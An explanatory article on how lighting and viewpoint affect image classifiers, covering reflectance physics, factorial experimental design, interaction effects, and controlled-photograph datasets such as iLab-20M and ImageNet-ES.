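# Robustness of image classifiers to lighting and viewpoint variation

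## How light and pose shape an image, and how an experiment can separate them

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a name for what is in it, such as "mug" or "fire engine". Current classifiers are neural networks trained on very large collections of photographs, and they are usually right on new photographs of the same sort. Robustness is the degree to which they stay right across different pictures of the same object.

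Lighting and viewpoint are the most ordinary causes of such a change. Lighting, or illumination, is the number, intensity, colour and direction of the light sources that illuminate a scene. Viewpoint is the camera's position and direction relative to the object. Pose is the object's position and orientation in the scene. A mug is still a mug under a red lamp or lying on its side, but the pixel values, which are the classifier's only input, can change almost completely.

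An experiment can measure robustness by changing the light or turning the object and counting the classifier's errors, but the causes of those errors can be hard to separate because light and pose affect the same pixels. When an object turns under a lamp, its shading also changes, so some of the errors that follow may come from the shading rather than the new view. Separating the two effects takes some physics, to know what each movement changes, and some statistics, to know which conditions to test.

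### From surface to pixel

In *Radiometry and Reflectance*, a teaching monograph from Columbia University, Nayar (2025) explains that the brightness of a point in an image depends on the illumination, the orientation of the surface and its reflectance, which is the material's ability to take light from one direction and send it out in another. These factors are hard to separate because the camera measures one number at each point while several are unknown.

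The simplest useful model covers matt surfaces, and Johann Heinrich Lambert introduced it in 1760. A Lambertian surface looks equally bright from every direction. Clay, plaster and paper come reasonably close. For such a surface,

pixel value = reflectance × light colour × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the surface normal (the direction perpendicular to the surface) and the direction to the lamp. Nayar's full expression also divides by π and by the square of the lamp's distance, but these are constants as long as the lamp stays equally far away and the camera keeps its exposure. When θ passes 90° the surface faces away from the lamp and the value is zero.

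In a colour image the multiplication happens separately in the red, green and blue channels. Take a greenish surface that reflects 20% of red light, 60% of green and 30% of blue:

| Light (red, green, blue) | Angle θ | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| White (1, 1, 1) | 0° | (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) |
| White at half intensity (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0° | (0.1, 0.3, 0.15) |
| Pure red (1, 0, 0) | 0° | (0.2, 0, 0) |
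| White (1, 1, 1) | 60° | (0.1, 0.3, 0.15) |

Halving the intensity does not change the proportions between the channels, so software can undo it by rescaling unless noise and rounding swamp the dark values. Red light leaves two channels empty, and rescaling cannot restore them. A surface with reflectance (0.2, 0.1, 0.9), which is strongly blue in daylight, also comes out as (0.2, 0, 0) under the red lamp, so the pixel no longer distinguishes green from blue. The last row shows that pose can have the same effect as dimming, since a surface tilted by 60° under full light gives exactly the same pixel as a surface that faces a lamp of half the strength.

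Coloured light can also remove an object's outline. In *RoboLight*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a closed box with eight programmable lamps and filmed a robot arm stacking red, green and blue cubes in it. They report that a cube can become nearly imperceptible when the light matches its colour. This follows from the formula. If a white table reflects 0.9 in every channel and a red cube reflects (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), both appear as (0.9, 0, 0) under pure red light, so no edge is visible between them.

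Most real objects are partly glossy, so the matt formula only approximates how they look. Nayar distinguishes body reflection, in which light enters the material and comes out with the material's colour, from surface reflection, which happens at the interface and for most materials keeps the lamp's colour. A blue plastic mug under a white lamp therefore has white highlights, which slide over the mug when the lamp or the camera moves. Very bright points also depart from the formula, because a sensor channel clips any value above its maximum, recording it as the maximum.

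### Light adds, accuracy does not

Scenes usually have more than one lamp, and here the physics is kind. The image under two lamps is the sum of the image under the first lamp alone and the image under the second alone. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1998), in *What Is the Set of Images of an Object under All Possible Illumination Conditions?*, write this for distant lamps and a convex matt object as

x = Σ max(B sᵢ, 0).

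Here x is the whole image as a list of pixels. Each row of B holds the reflectance times the surface normal at one image point, sᵢ holds the strength and direction of lamp i, and "max" sets to zero the points that face away from that lamp (those in "attached shadow"). The max must be applied to each lamp separately, before the contributions are summed. For example, if one lamp is at 120° to a patch's normal and an equal lamp is at 60°, the first contributes nothing, because its cosine is −0.5 and the patch is in shadow, and the second contributes 0.5, for a total of 0.5. Adding the two lamps before applying the max would give −0.5 + 0.5 = 0 and wrongly predict a black patch.

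Objects with hollows and protrusions also cast shadows on themselves, which the short formula leaves out. Additivity still holds with these shadows. Belhumeur and Kriegman extend their result on the geometry of the set of images to objects of any shape and to more general reflectance.

Jin and colleagues checked the principle on real images. They filmed the same robot movements under separate lighting conditions, mixed the recordings by computer, and compared the mixtures with recordings made under the combined light. The match was close when they mixed high-dynamic-range images, in which a pixel's value is proportional to the light that arrived. Averages of ordinary PNG files deviated visibly. PNG and JPEG files store a compressed value, roughly the light raised to the power 1/2.2. If each of two lamps gives a linear value of 0.2, the files store about 0.48 for each, which sums to 0.96,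 but the correct stored value for both lamps together is about 0.66. Anyone who blends photographs to make test images has to do so before this compression.

The additivity of light does not extend to a classifier's answers, because a network is a highly non-linear function of the pixels. It can classify an object correctly under the left lamp alone and the right lamp alone, but incorrectly when both are on. Adding light makes test images easy to produce, but experimenters still have to run the classifier on each one.

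### Turning the object, moving the camera, moving the lamp

The greenish patch has pixel value (0.2, 0.6, 0.3) when it faces both the camera and the lamp. Turning the object by 60° lowers the value to (0.1, 0.3, 0.15). If the object instead stays still and the camera moves 60° around it in the opposite direction, the camera records the same side of the object at the same slant and with the same outline, but the patch keeps its original value because neither it nor the lamp has moved. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states that matt surfaces look essentially the same from any viewpoint, which allows different views to be compared directly under constant light.

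Two experiments described as varying "the view by 60°" can produce different pictures if one turns a matt object and the other moves the camera around it, because only turning the object changes its shading.

Researchers who reconstruct objects from video use this difference. In *Dynamic Inverse Rendering for Enhanced Material-Lighting Decomposition*, Yunus, Ummenhofer and colleagues (2026) aim to recover an object's material and the surrounding light from images, which is hard because many combinations of the two can produce the same colour. When the object turns by a rotation R, a surface normal n becomes Rn while the light stays put, so each point of the surface meets the light at a series of new angles. When a camera circles a static object, those angles don't change. In tests on synthetic objects, Yunus and colleagues recovered the material significantly more accurately from moving objects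 than from static ones. The extra variation helps reconstruction, but it is a confound in an experiment on viewpoint because the lighting on the surface changes along with the view.

*Directionally Factorized Illumination with Spherical Harmonic Rotation* (Dou, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) works out the matching case of a lamp mounted on the camera, as on an endoscope or an underwater vehicle. The light that a point on a matt surface receives then depends only on the point's position and normal relative to the camera. Turning an object in front of a fixed camera and lamp therefore produces the same object pixels as moving the camera and lamp together around a fixed object, and the images can differ only in the background.

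Three relations are in play, and moving any one body changes two of them:

| What moves | Object to camera | Object to lamp | Camera to lamp | Effect on a matt object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | changes | changes | constant | new view and new shading |
| Camera | changes | constant | changes | new view, same shading |
| Lamp | constant | changes | changes | same view, new shading |

The shading of a matt object does not depend on where the camera is relative to the lamp, so moving the camera isolates viewpoint and moving the lamp isolates illumination. On a glossy object, neither movement fully isolates one factor, because highlights depend on the positions of the camera, lamp and object together.

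Distance follows a similar pattern. Nayar shows that moving the camera back doesn't change a surface's brightness in the image, because each pixel gathers light from a larger area but collects less from each point, and the two effects cancel. Doubling the lamp's distance from the surface cuts the light reaching it to a quarter. An object therefore gets smaller and darker in the image when it moves away from a fixed lamp and camera, but only smaller when the camera alone moves back.

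Even when the object has to turn, an experimenter can separate the effects of pose and lighting by turning the lamp with it. This has the same effect as moving the camera, except on the background. Another option is to light the object evenly from all sides, so that a convex matt object has no shading to change. Many test sets do neither. Rotating an object on a turntable under a fixed studio lamp is convenient, but it changes both the pose and the direction of the light relative to the object.

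### Testing combinations

A factor is one property of the scene that an experiment varies, such as light colour or the object's yaw (its rotation about the vertical axis). The reference condition is the standard light and pose against which the experimenter measures a change. A one-factor-at-a-time design changes a single factor and keeps the others at their reference values. A factorial design tests every combination of the factors' values.

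Changing one factor at a time works well when the factors act independently. Rocke (2026), in the lecture slides *Factorial Designs at Two Levels*, gives a chemical example in which they do not. A pilot plant gives a yield of 60 at 160 °C with catalyst A. Raising the temperature to 180 °C increases the yield to 72, while switching to catalyst B at 160 °C reduces it to 52. An engineer who tested only those three settings would choose the higher temperature, reject catalyst B, and expect a yield of about 64 from making both changes. The combination gave 83. The textbook chapter *DoE for Troubleshooting and Improvement* says more generally that changing one factor at a time is not effective when simultaneous changes to several factors cause the result.

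The same arithmetic applies to a classifier. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reference pose | New pose |
|---|---|---|
| Reference light | 90% | 50% |
| New light | 80% | 25% |

The new light costs 10 points on its own and the new pose costs 40. If the two losses simply added up, accuracy under both would be 90 − 10 − 40 = 40%. The measured figure is 25%. The interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate effects do not predict, is the difference:

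25 − 80 − 50 + 90 = −15 points.

The new light lowers accuracy by 10 points in the reference pose and by 25 points in the new pose. An experiment that changes one factor at a time never fills the bottom right cell, so it cannot measure the extra 15-point drop.

The table also gives the main effect of each factor, which is the average change in accuracy when that factor changes, taken over the values of the other. For light it is the mean of −10 and −25, or −17.5 points, and for pose the mean of −40 and −55, or −47.5 points. A one-factor-at-a-time design reports −10 and −40 instead, so "the effect of lighting" can mean two different numbers for the same classifier on the same images. The interaction coefficient also depends on how the factors are coded. Rocke shows that coding the two values of a factor as 0 and 1 makes the interaction a difference of differences, which is the −15 above. Coding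 them as −1 and 1, the usual choice in industrial statistics, gives a coefficient of −3.75 for the same four cells. The conclusions are identical, but a reader who compares coefficients from two papers has to check the coding first.

Whether light and pose interact depends partly on the scale. Adding the losses in percentage points predicts a joint accuracy of 40%. A second rule multiplies the shares of correct answers that survive each change. The new light keeps 80/90 of them and the new pose keeps 50/90, so together they should leave 90 × (80/90) × (50/90), or about 44%. A third rule uses odds, the ratio of right to wrong answers, which are 9 in the reference condition, 4 under the new light alone and 1 in the new pose alone. It predicts odds of 4 × 1/9, or an accuracy of about 31%. The invented 25% is below all three predictions, so light and pose reinforce each other under every rule.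 If the joint accuracy had been 35%, the two changes would make each other worse under the additive rule but soften each other under the odds rule. A small interaction in percentage points is therefore weak evidence about how light and pose combine.

The interaction also has more sampling noise than any single cell, because it combines the errors of all four. With 100 independent images in each cell of the table, the standard error of the −15 is about 8 points, so the interaction is only borderline distinguishable from chance. With 1,000 images per cell, the standard error falls below 3 points. Using the same objects in all four cells usually reduces the noise, because differences in difficulty between objects then cancel out.

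A factorial design requires many images. With two values per factor, five factors need 32 combinations, and realistic settings need more than two values per factor. Thirty-six views at ten-degree steps, under eight lamp positions and three colours, already make 864 images of a single object. Belhumeur and Kriegman remark that crossing all poses with all illuminations quickly becomes unmanageable. Rendered test sets, such as PUG: ImageNet, ease the problem because software can set the lamp and the object exactly, as many times as needed.

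### Floors and the missing common scale

A classifier that picks at random among ten labels is right 10% of the time, and among a thousand labels 0.1% of the time. When accuracy is already near chance, a further change of light or pose can lower it very little. Suppose a harsh light takes accuracy from 90% to 40% and a hard pose takes it from 90% to 30%. The additive prediction for both together is −20%, which is impossible. Even if the measured accuracy is 0%, the interaction is at least 20 points, as though the hard pose protected the classifier against the harsh light. This is a floor effect, not evidence about how the network handles shading. Experimenters can avoid it by choosing changes mild enough that accuracy under both together stays well above chance. A ceiling can also hide the effect of light. If accuracy stays at 99% under every light in the reference pose, the test may be too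 easy to reveal what light does.

A finding that light matters less than pose depends on which lighting and pose changes were tested. In the invented table, the pose change does four times as much harm as the lighting change, but a dimmer lamp or a smaller turn would give a different ratio and might reverse the ranking. Comparing the two requires a common scale of severity, and no natural one exists, because degrees of yaw can't be converted into lux. Belhumeur and Kriegman point out that an object's pose has six dimensions, three for position and three for orientation, while the set of possible lighting conditions has infinitely many.

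Their example gives reason not to assume that light changes an image less than pose does. They show two photographs of one face, with the same expression and viewpoint, in which the direction of the light differs by less than 45°. Only a small fraction of the edges in one photograph also appear in the other. They also cite an observation from face recognition that a change of lighting often alters an image more than a change of person does.

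Changing each factor by the same percentage does not make their effects comparable. Jin and colleagues did something similar with a robot control program that had learned stacking from demonstrations. They halved the blue component of the light, the lamps on the right-hand side, and the overall intensity, one at a time. Success at placing the last cube fell from 70% to 40%, 10% and 20% respectively, though the colour shift produced the most consistent drop across all three of their tasks. These 50% changes were not equal in size. The reference light for stacking was an equal mix of red and blue, so halving the blue removed about a quarter of the light's channel total, while halving every lamp removed half. Each success rate also came from only 20 trials, so most have a standard error of around 10 percentage points. In addition, a robot that misses a cube is failing to locate it, which is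 a different task from naming it.

Changes in light and pose can be matched on several defensible scales. One is how much they change pixel values, but halving the exposure changes nearly every pixel and is easy to undo, while a small turn changes few and can hide a handle. Another is how often they occur in everyday photographs, which requires a survey of everyday lighting and poses. A third is how much they slow people's recognition of objects. Probably the most honest course is to publish accuracy at every setting tested, so readers can apply their own scale, and to limit any ranking of light against pose to the ranges in the experiment.

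### Two kinds of pretrained classifier

Most experiments on light and pose test a pretrained classifier, one already trained on a large image collection, without training it further. Its failures then reflect what the photographs in that collection did or did not contain.

A supervised classifier learns from images labeled from a fixed list of categories. The standard collection is ImageNet, whose usual list has 1,000 categories. The network computes a score for each category and outputs the one with the highest score. ResNet-101, a widely used network of this type, can output "water tower" or "miniskirt" because both are on the list, and it must output a listed category even when the object in the image doesn't belong to any of them.

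CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, trained together on about 400 million captioned pictures. Each network turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a point in a shared space. Training moves the embeddings of a picture and its own caption closer together and those of mismatched pairs further apart. To classify an image, the experimenter writes a phrase for each candidate label, such as "a photo of a mug", and picks the label whose text embedding is closest to the image embedding. For an image x, phrases t₁ to t_K, an image network f and a text network g, the answer is the k that maximises the cosine similarity between f(x) and g(t_k). This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled training examples for the particular list of labels.

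The experimenter chooses how many labels a CLIP model picks from and how they are worded, and both choices affect its accuracy. Random guessing is right 10% of the time with ten labels, but only 0.1% of the time with ImageNet's thousand. A CLIP model with a short list may therefore look more robust to unusual lighting than a supervised network with a long one, only because its list is shorter. A fair comparison gives both models the same labels.

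### Two senses of adversarial vulnerability

So far the experimenter has picked the lights and poses in advance and averaged over them. In an adversarial test, the experimenter looks for failures instead. The phrase "adversarial vulnerability to lighting" has two meanings in this literature that are easy to confuse.

A scene-parameter attack searches over light, pose or camera settings for a scene that the classifier gets wrong. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, argued for this kind of test because arbitrary changes to pixels do not correspond to anything that happens when light forms an image, whereas a change of lamp does. The usual measure is the attack rate, the share of correctly classified images for which the search finds an error. The attack rate can be high even when average accuracy is high. If every object in a test set fails under 2 of 100 lamp positions,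 average accuracy is 98% and a thorough search has an attack rate of 100%. The attack rate also rises with the range that the search may explore, which makes the lack of a common scale a more serious problem here. A failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, because a better search might find an error.

Searches of this kind have varied pose more often than light. In *RenderBender*, Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 works on attacks that use differentiable rendering, which computes how each pixel responds to small changes in a scene. They counted 15 that altered surface textures, 7 shapes, 5 pose and 2 illumination, and attributed the neglect of light to a lack of tools for controlling it realistically across a whole scene. As with the turntable, a search that turns an object under a fixed lamp changes its shading along with its pose, and the error may depend on both. Separating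 their effects requires holding the harmful view fixed while changing the lamp, or running a camera search and a light search in the same scenes.

In the other sense, the attack is on the pixels, and the light or viewpoint changes afterwards. A pixel attack is a small change to the pixels of an image, computed to cause an error. Attackers have also printed such patterns and attached them to solid objects, where they may no longer cause the error under a new lamp or from a new angle. The matt formula gives a first idea of how a new lamp affects a printed pattern. The pattern is a small change in reflectance, so the light multiplies it like any other part of the surface. Under a pure red lamp, for example, the pattern's green and blue components disappear. The lamp does not affect a pattern added to the image file after the photograph is taken.

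Testing whether an attack survives a change of light again requires four conditions: the object with and without the adversarial pattern, each under the old light and the new. Counting the errors that persist under the new light is not enough, because if the classifier also fails on the clean object in that light, its failure on the patterned object is not evidence that the pattern still works.

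## Real photographs taken under controlled light

The most direct way to test a classifier under changing light is to photograph a real object under a lamp. The pictures then include highlights, cast shadows, light reflected off the tabletop and sensor noise, none of which has to be modelled. Taking the photographs is laborious because every combination of lamp and pose needs its own exposure. Some researchers have automated the photography of small toys. Others have photographed flat pictures instead of objects, or altered the colours of existing photographs.

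### A turntable with eleven cameras and four lamps

*iLab-20M* (Borji, Izadi and Itti, 2016) presents almost 22 million photographs of 704 toy vehicles in 15 categories, including boats, buses, tanks, helicopters and flying saucers. Each toy stood on a 14-inch turntable that stopped at eight angles, 45° apart, and eleven webcams on a semicircular arch photographed it at every stop. Four LED bulbs at the corners provided five lighting conditions (all four together or any one alone). Each camera also used three focus values. This gives 8 × 11 × 5 × 3 = 1,320 pictures of each toy on each background. Every toy appears on at least 14 backgrounds, most of them printed satellite images.

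The team switched off the cameras' automatic white balance and exposure so that any difference between two pictures would come from something the experimenters chose to vary. Automatic white balance estimates the colour of the light from the picture itself, so it might correct a red bus differently on a red sheet than on a blue one, even under the same lamp. Automatic exposure would brighten a dark toy and darken a pale one. The cameras' white balance was fixed for a colour temperature of 3,100 kelvin, close to the bulbs' 3,000, so white paper should come out nearly white.

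Borji and colleagues made one exception to the exposure lock, setting the exposure to 125 with all four lamps on and to 450 with a single lamp. If the setting is proportional to exposure time and the lamps are equally strong, the sensor collects 4 × 125 = 500 units of light with four lamps and 450 with one. The longer exposure therefore cancels nearly all the difference in brightness, so the lighting conditions in this dataset differ mainly in the direction of the light and the shadows it casts. The colour of the light stays the same because all the bulbs have the same colour temperature.

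Rotating the toy on this turntable changes both its shading and the view, whereas switching webcams changes only the view, apart from highlights. If the lamps form a square around the plate, giving the toy a quarter-turn and switching to the next lamp removes this confound, because the light on the toy stays the same while a new side faces the camera. The dataset already contains the pictures for that comparison.

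### What AlexNet tolerated

Borji and colleagues tested AlexNet, a 2012 network, pretrained on ImageNet. Most of their numbers measure how much information about the lamp, the rotation or the camera survives inside the network, rather than accuracy under a changed lamp. In this test, called a readout, the team recorded a layer's activity for many pictures of boats, buses, tanks and flying saucers, then trained a simple classifier to predict the value of one of these factors from that activity. The figures below are for pool5, the last layer before the network's fully connected ones.

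| Factor | Values to choose from | Chance | Readout (2016 paper) | Readout (2015 preprint) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 5 | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Turntable rotation | 4 | 25% | 62% | 77% |
| Camera | 6 | 17% | 77% | 62% |

The last column comes from an earlier version of the same work, *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (Borji, Izadi and Itti, 2015), with the rotation and camera figures swapped. Both versions conclude that camera view is the hardest factor to read out. The 2015 numbers support that conclusion, but the 2016 numbers contradict it, since 77% among six options is further above chance than 62% among four. The order of rotation and camera view is therefore best treated as unknown. Lighting is at 100% in both versions.

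The perfect readout of lighting from pool5 shows that the layer records which lamp was on. It doesn't show that the classifier is sensitive to lighting, because a classifier can carry this information and still name the object correctly. In fc7, a layer closer to the output, all these factors were harder to read out, while the object's category remained easy to read. AlexNet seems to encode the lighting in its middle layers and lose much of that information before the output.

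The closest thing to a test of tolerance used seven vehicle categories. A classifier trained on toy pictures using AlexNet's unchanged ImageNet features was right 92.5% of the time. After fine-tuning, in which the network itself was trained further on the toys, accuracy rose to 99.9%, or two errors in 1,950 pictures. So a network of that period could classify the toys almost perfectly under these lamps and in these poses once it had trained on them. But this accuracy is too high to show any difference between the factors.

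In a harder test, Borji and colleagues trained a four-way classifier on 2,000 ImageNet photographs of boats, tanks, buses and trains, then tested it on photographs of toy versions. It scored 96.5% on other ImageNet photographs and 55.6% on the toys, where guessing gives 25%. This 41-point drop resembles the failures that later studies found in pretrained classifiers, but its cause is unclear because the toy photographs differ from the ImageNet ones in texture and background as well as in lighting and viewing angle. The paper doesn't break down the 55.6% by lamp and by rotation, which would have shown how much each contributed to the drop.

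Learning transferred between objects, but how well depended on the factor. A readout trained on the four categories identified the lighting equally well for Formula 1 cars, which were not in its training data. It was noticeably worse at identifying rotation and camera view for the new category. This difference makes physical sense, because shadows fall to the same side of most toys, whereas the appearance of a 45° turn depends on the toy's shape.

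It is less clear whether learning one factor helps with another. The team fine-tuned AlexNet to identify the rotation and the camera, one after the other, in both orders. With the camera last, readout accuracy was 89.2% for camera and 93.8% for rotation. With rotation last, it was 77.1% for camera and 95.3% for rotation. Camera accuracy was therefore 12 points lower when the camera was learned first, while rotation accuracy differed little between the two orders. These differences indicate how much the second round of training overwrote the first, but without a network trained on one factor alone for comparison, they can't establish that learning one factor helped with the other. Lighting was not part of this experiment.

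Borji and colleagues compared the effects of lighting and viewpoint by training a boat-or-tank classifier on 275 pictures of toys in which only one factor varied, then testing it on 3,000 ImageNet photographs. The classifier performed best after training on varied camera positions, second best with varied rotation, and worst with varied lighting. Removing camera variation from a larger training set also hurt performance the most. The researchers call lighting's low rank surprising. It seems less so given that they used eleven cameras spread over an arch but only five arrangements of identical bulbs, and that the exposure setting evened out differences in brightness.

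### A factorial design without a factorial analysis

The dataset includes every combination of lighting condition, rotation and camera, so researchers can use it to measure how these factors interact, which a one-factor-at-a-time design does not allow. There are 40 combinations of lighting and rotation, and all 704 toys were photographed in each. The standard error of the accuracy in a single combination is therefore below 2 percentage points, even if each toy is counted only once. A researcher would only need to run a classifier on the photographs and compute its accuracy for each combination.

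Borji and colleagues varied one factor while holding the others constant, held one constant while varying the others, or varied all of them and reported one overall figure. None of these tests measures how light and pose interact.

Later researchers mostly used iLab-20M for other purposes. *CURE-OR* (2018), which introduces another dataset of objects under controlled conditions, notes that work with iLab-20M mainly tested methods for learning invariance and did not analyse which factors affect recognition. *Learning to Recognize Objects by Retaining other Factors of Variation* (2016) describes a network that learned each toy's identity and pose together and recognised the toys better than AlexNet. *Three approaches to facilitate DNN generalization to objects in out-of-distribution orientations* (2021) uses six vehicle categories and six orientations from iLab-2M, a smaller release. A later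 section covers that paper's own robot-arm photographs of ten objects.

### Photographing ImageNet again

Toy vehicles cover only a few of the categories that a general classifier is trained to recognise. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) covers more by using existing pictures. The team displayed 2,000 images from Tiny ImageNet, a 200-category subset of ImageNet, on a large television in a blacked-out room and photographed the screen with a Canon camera, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. The camera set the exposure automatically for five shots of each picture. For the rest, the team used different combinations of ISO (the sensor's sensitivity), shutter speed and aperture, with 27 combinations in the test half. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images and varies the camera settings, which iLab-20M keeps fixed.

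Camera settings affected accuracy far more than the lamps did. ResNet-50 correctly classified 86.3% of the original pictures but only 32.2% of those taken with automatic exposure. Rephotographing the pictures caused little of this drop, since accuracy was 80.1% with the best single manual setting. That figure is slightly inflated because the team chose the setting using the test pictures. Under automatic exposure, switching the lamps on or off changed accuracy by only 2.4 to 4.4 percentage points, depending on the model.

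The effect of the lamps also depended on the camera settings. In the group of settings that suited it best, ResNet-50 scored 79.0% with the lamps on and 78.5% with them off. At other fixed settings, turning the lamps on or off changed one model's accuracy by as much as 18.2 points. An experiment with a single camera setting would have missed this interaction between illumination and exposure, and could have shown anything from a negligible to a severe effect of lighting.

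A television emits its own light, which makes it a poor subject for studying room light. For a follow-up paper, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, Baek, Han and colleagues (2025) printed 1,000 of the pictures on matt plastic sheets and photographed them under six combinations of brightness from a left and a right lamp. The resulting set, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 images. The paper also introduces Lens, a method that chooses the camera's settings without changing the classifier. The camera photographs the scene at all 27 settings, the classifier labels every shot, and Lens keeps the shot whose top label has the highest probability.

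| Model | Original pictures | Screen, auto exposure | Screen, Lens | Print, auto exposure | Print, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 78.6% | 17.6% | 43.3% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 85.3% | 30.8% | 55.3% |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9% | 79.0% | 93.0% | 45.5% | 74.4% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 93.1% | 62.8% | 82.9% |
| Mean of 12 models | 90.7% | 59.8% | 85.6% | 34.2% | 59.8% |

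OpenCLIP-h is an open version of CLIP, and DINOv2-g is a 1.1-billion-parameter network trained on unlabeled images. They beat ResNet-50 by about 9 points on the original pictures, and by 28 and 45 points on the prints under automatic exposure. Larger models and broader training data therefore do improve robustness in a way the usual test does not show, although the best of them still lost 32 points.

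The fall from 59.8% on the screen to 34.2% on paper cannot be attributed to harsher lighting alone, because the material changed along with the set of lamps. Comparing the two datasets at the one lamp setting they share would separate the causes, but the averages in the table pool all the settings.

Much of the loss came from the exposure rather than the scene, since classifiers often gave the right answer when Lens chose a different photograph of the same print under the same lamp. The shots it chose were often too dark or too bright for a person to make out details. Lens does poorly when a classifier is confident in a wrong answer. A perfect chooser, which picks a correctly classified shot whenever one exists, would reach 77.3% on the prints, against 59.8% for Lens. Part of that gap can't be closed, because 27 shots also give a classifier 27 chances to be right by luck. On the screen pictures,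 the perfect chooser reaches 95.4%, compared with 90.7% on the original images. Its score comes from a best-case search over camera settings, so it overstates a model's robustness, while an attack rate understates it. Speed also limits practical use, since 27 shots take 2.4 seconds.

Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, repeated the test with zero-shot classification by CLIP ViT-B/16. Accuracy was 87.6% on the originals, 49.0% on the screen pictures with automatic exposure and 37.7% on the prints. Lens raised accuracy to 82.5% on the screen pictures and 61.1% on the prints. Their own method, which reached 87.9% and 67.3%, keeps several shots whose statistics inside the network most resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures and takes a vote among the predictions for those shots. Altering brightness and colour in software afterwards mostly made existing adaptation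 methods worse. Later adjustment cannot restore detail lost to a clipped sensor channel or to noise in a dark region.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how a 2026 model would score. A badly exposed picture still poses the same optical problem for any model.

### Why a flat picture cannot test shading or pose

Every part of a print faces the same way, so light reaches the whole sheet at nearly the same angle (θ in the matt formula). Moving the lamp makes the picture brighter or darker, perhaps with a gentle gradient from one side to the other, but it can't move the shading on the objects depicted. A photograph of a mug lit from the left still shows a mug lit from the left when the only lamp in the room is on the right.

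Room light affects a photograph of a screen differently from a photograph of a print, because the screen emits its own picture and the lamps add a reflection on top. Suppose two regions of a screen emit 0.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 4 to 1, and the glass reflects 0.1 of room light everywhere. The camera then receives 0.9 and 0.3, a ratio of 3 to 1. Halving the light on a print with the same two values gives 0.4 and 0.1, and the ratio stays at 4 to 1. "Lights on" therefore lowers contrast in ImageNet-ES, while a brighter lamp in ImageNet-ES Diverse scales up the brightness of the whole picture until the sensor clips.

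Neither dataset can test robustness to pose. The camera stays fixed in both, and moving it around a print would foreshorten the picture without revealing the back of the mug. Baek and colleagues acknowledge in the 2024 paper that photographing displays may miss the interaction between light and solid objects. Across 200 categories, their datasets measure robustness to the effects of lighting that do not depend on an object's shape, namely changes in exposure, contrast and noise.

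### Wrong white balance

The camera's white balance also affects how the colour of light appears in the image a classifier receives. A yellowish lamp with colour (1, 0.8, 0.5) makes white paper register as (1, 0.8, 0.5) on the sensor. White balance divides each channel by the estimated colour of the lamp, which brings the paper back to (1, 1, 1). If the camera wrongly estimates that the lamp is daylight, it skips that division and the paper stays orange. The opposite error turns a daylight scene blue. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, point out that people tend to discard such pictures, so training sets gathered from the web contain few images with a strong colour cast.

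Dividing the channels again afterwards does not reliably repair a finished picture. After white balance, the camera applies tone curves and adjusts hue and saturation, which mixes the channels and bends their values. For the same reason, multiplying the channels of a finished photograph is a poor imitation of a white-balance error. Afifi and Brown learned the imitation from examples instead. They started from 1,797 correctly balanced pictures, each with ten other renderings of the same sensor data: five colour temperatures from 2,850 to 7,500 kelvin, in two photographic styles. For each pair they found the matrix M that minimises

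‖M φ(correct picture) − altered picture‖,

where φ lists, for each pixel, the values R, G and B together with their products and squares, nine numbers in all. To alter a new photograph, their program looks up the 25 examples with the most similar colours, averages their matrices with more weight on the closer matches, and applies the result.

Afifi and Brown altered the ImageNet validation pictures in this way, leaving out 899 grey ones, and obtained 491,010 images. Six pretrained networks lost between 10.2 points (VGG-19) and 11.2 points (AlexNet) of accuracy. ResNet-101 lost 10.9, so greater depth gave no protection. These are averages over all ten versions of each picture, and Afifi and Brown remark that one of the five temperatures usually looks close to correct, so the strongest casts must reduce accuracy by more than 11 points.

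The correction the researchers wanted to test uses nearly the same method as the simulation, so they also built an independent test set. They used Adobe's software to render 518 raw files, which store the sensor's values before any processing, with correct and incorrect white balance. They used this set to test two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories.

| Network | Automatic white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected by software | Wrong, network trained on simulated errors |
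|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| SmallNet | 46.7% | 40.4% | 46.1% | 49.6% |

Correcting the pictures recovered about two thirds of AlexNet's loss and nine tenths of SmallNet's. Training on simulated errors recovered more, but it also raised SmallNet's score on well-balanced pictures to 49.4%, so part of SmallNet's gain was a general improvement. The losses here were about 6 points, less than half of the roughly 14 points the same networks lost on simulated errors in CIFAR-10's own test pictures. The simulation may therefore exaggerate the effect, and the 11 points on ImageNet may not be exact. The gap could also arise because the two sets contain different photographs.

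The six ImageNet networks date from 2012 to 2015. CLIP and its successors were trained on far more varied images and may well lose less accuracy. A white-balance error is also milder than a strongly coloured lamp, because all three colour channels still carry a signal.

### Toys, few lamps and found photographs

The main advantage of real photographs over rendered ones is that they include the effects of a real camera. ResNet-50 lost 54 points on ImageNet-ES, mostly because of exposures that an ordinary camera set automatically, and a renderer with an ideal sensor would not have produced this loss. Photographs also capture how real materials reflect light. The images in iLab-20M record the actual gloss on a moulded toy and the colour that a printed background reflects onto its underside, both of which a renderer has to approximate.

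The controlled setup limits the range of objects and lighting. A toy tank has the outline of a real tank but not its texture or size, and a classifier choosing among seven kinds of vehicle can't make the fine-grained errors that are possible with ImageNet's thousand categories. Four identical bulbs don't reproduce the light of a low sun, an overcast sky or a neon sign.

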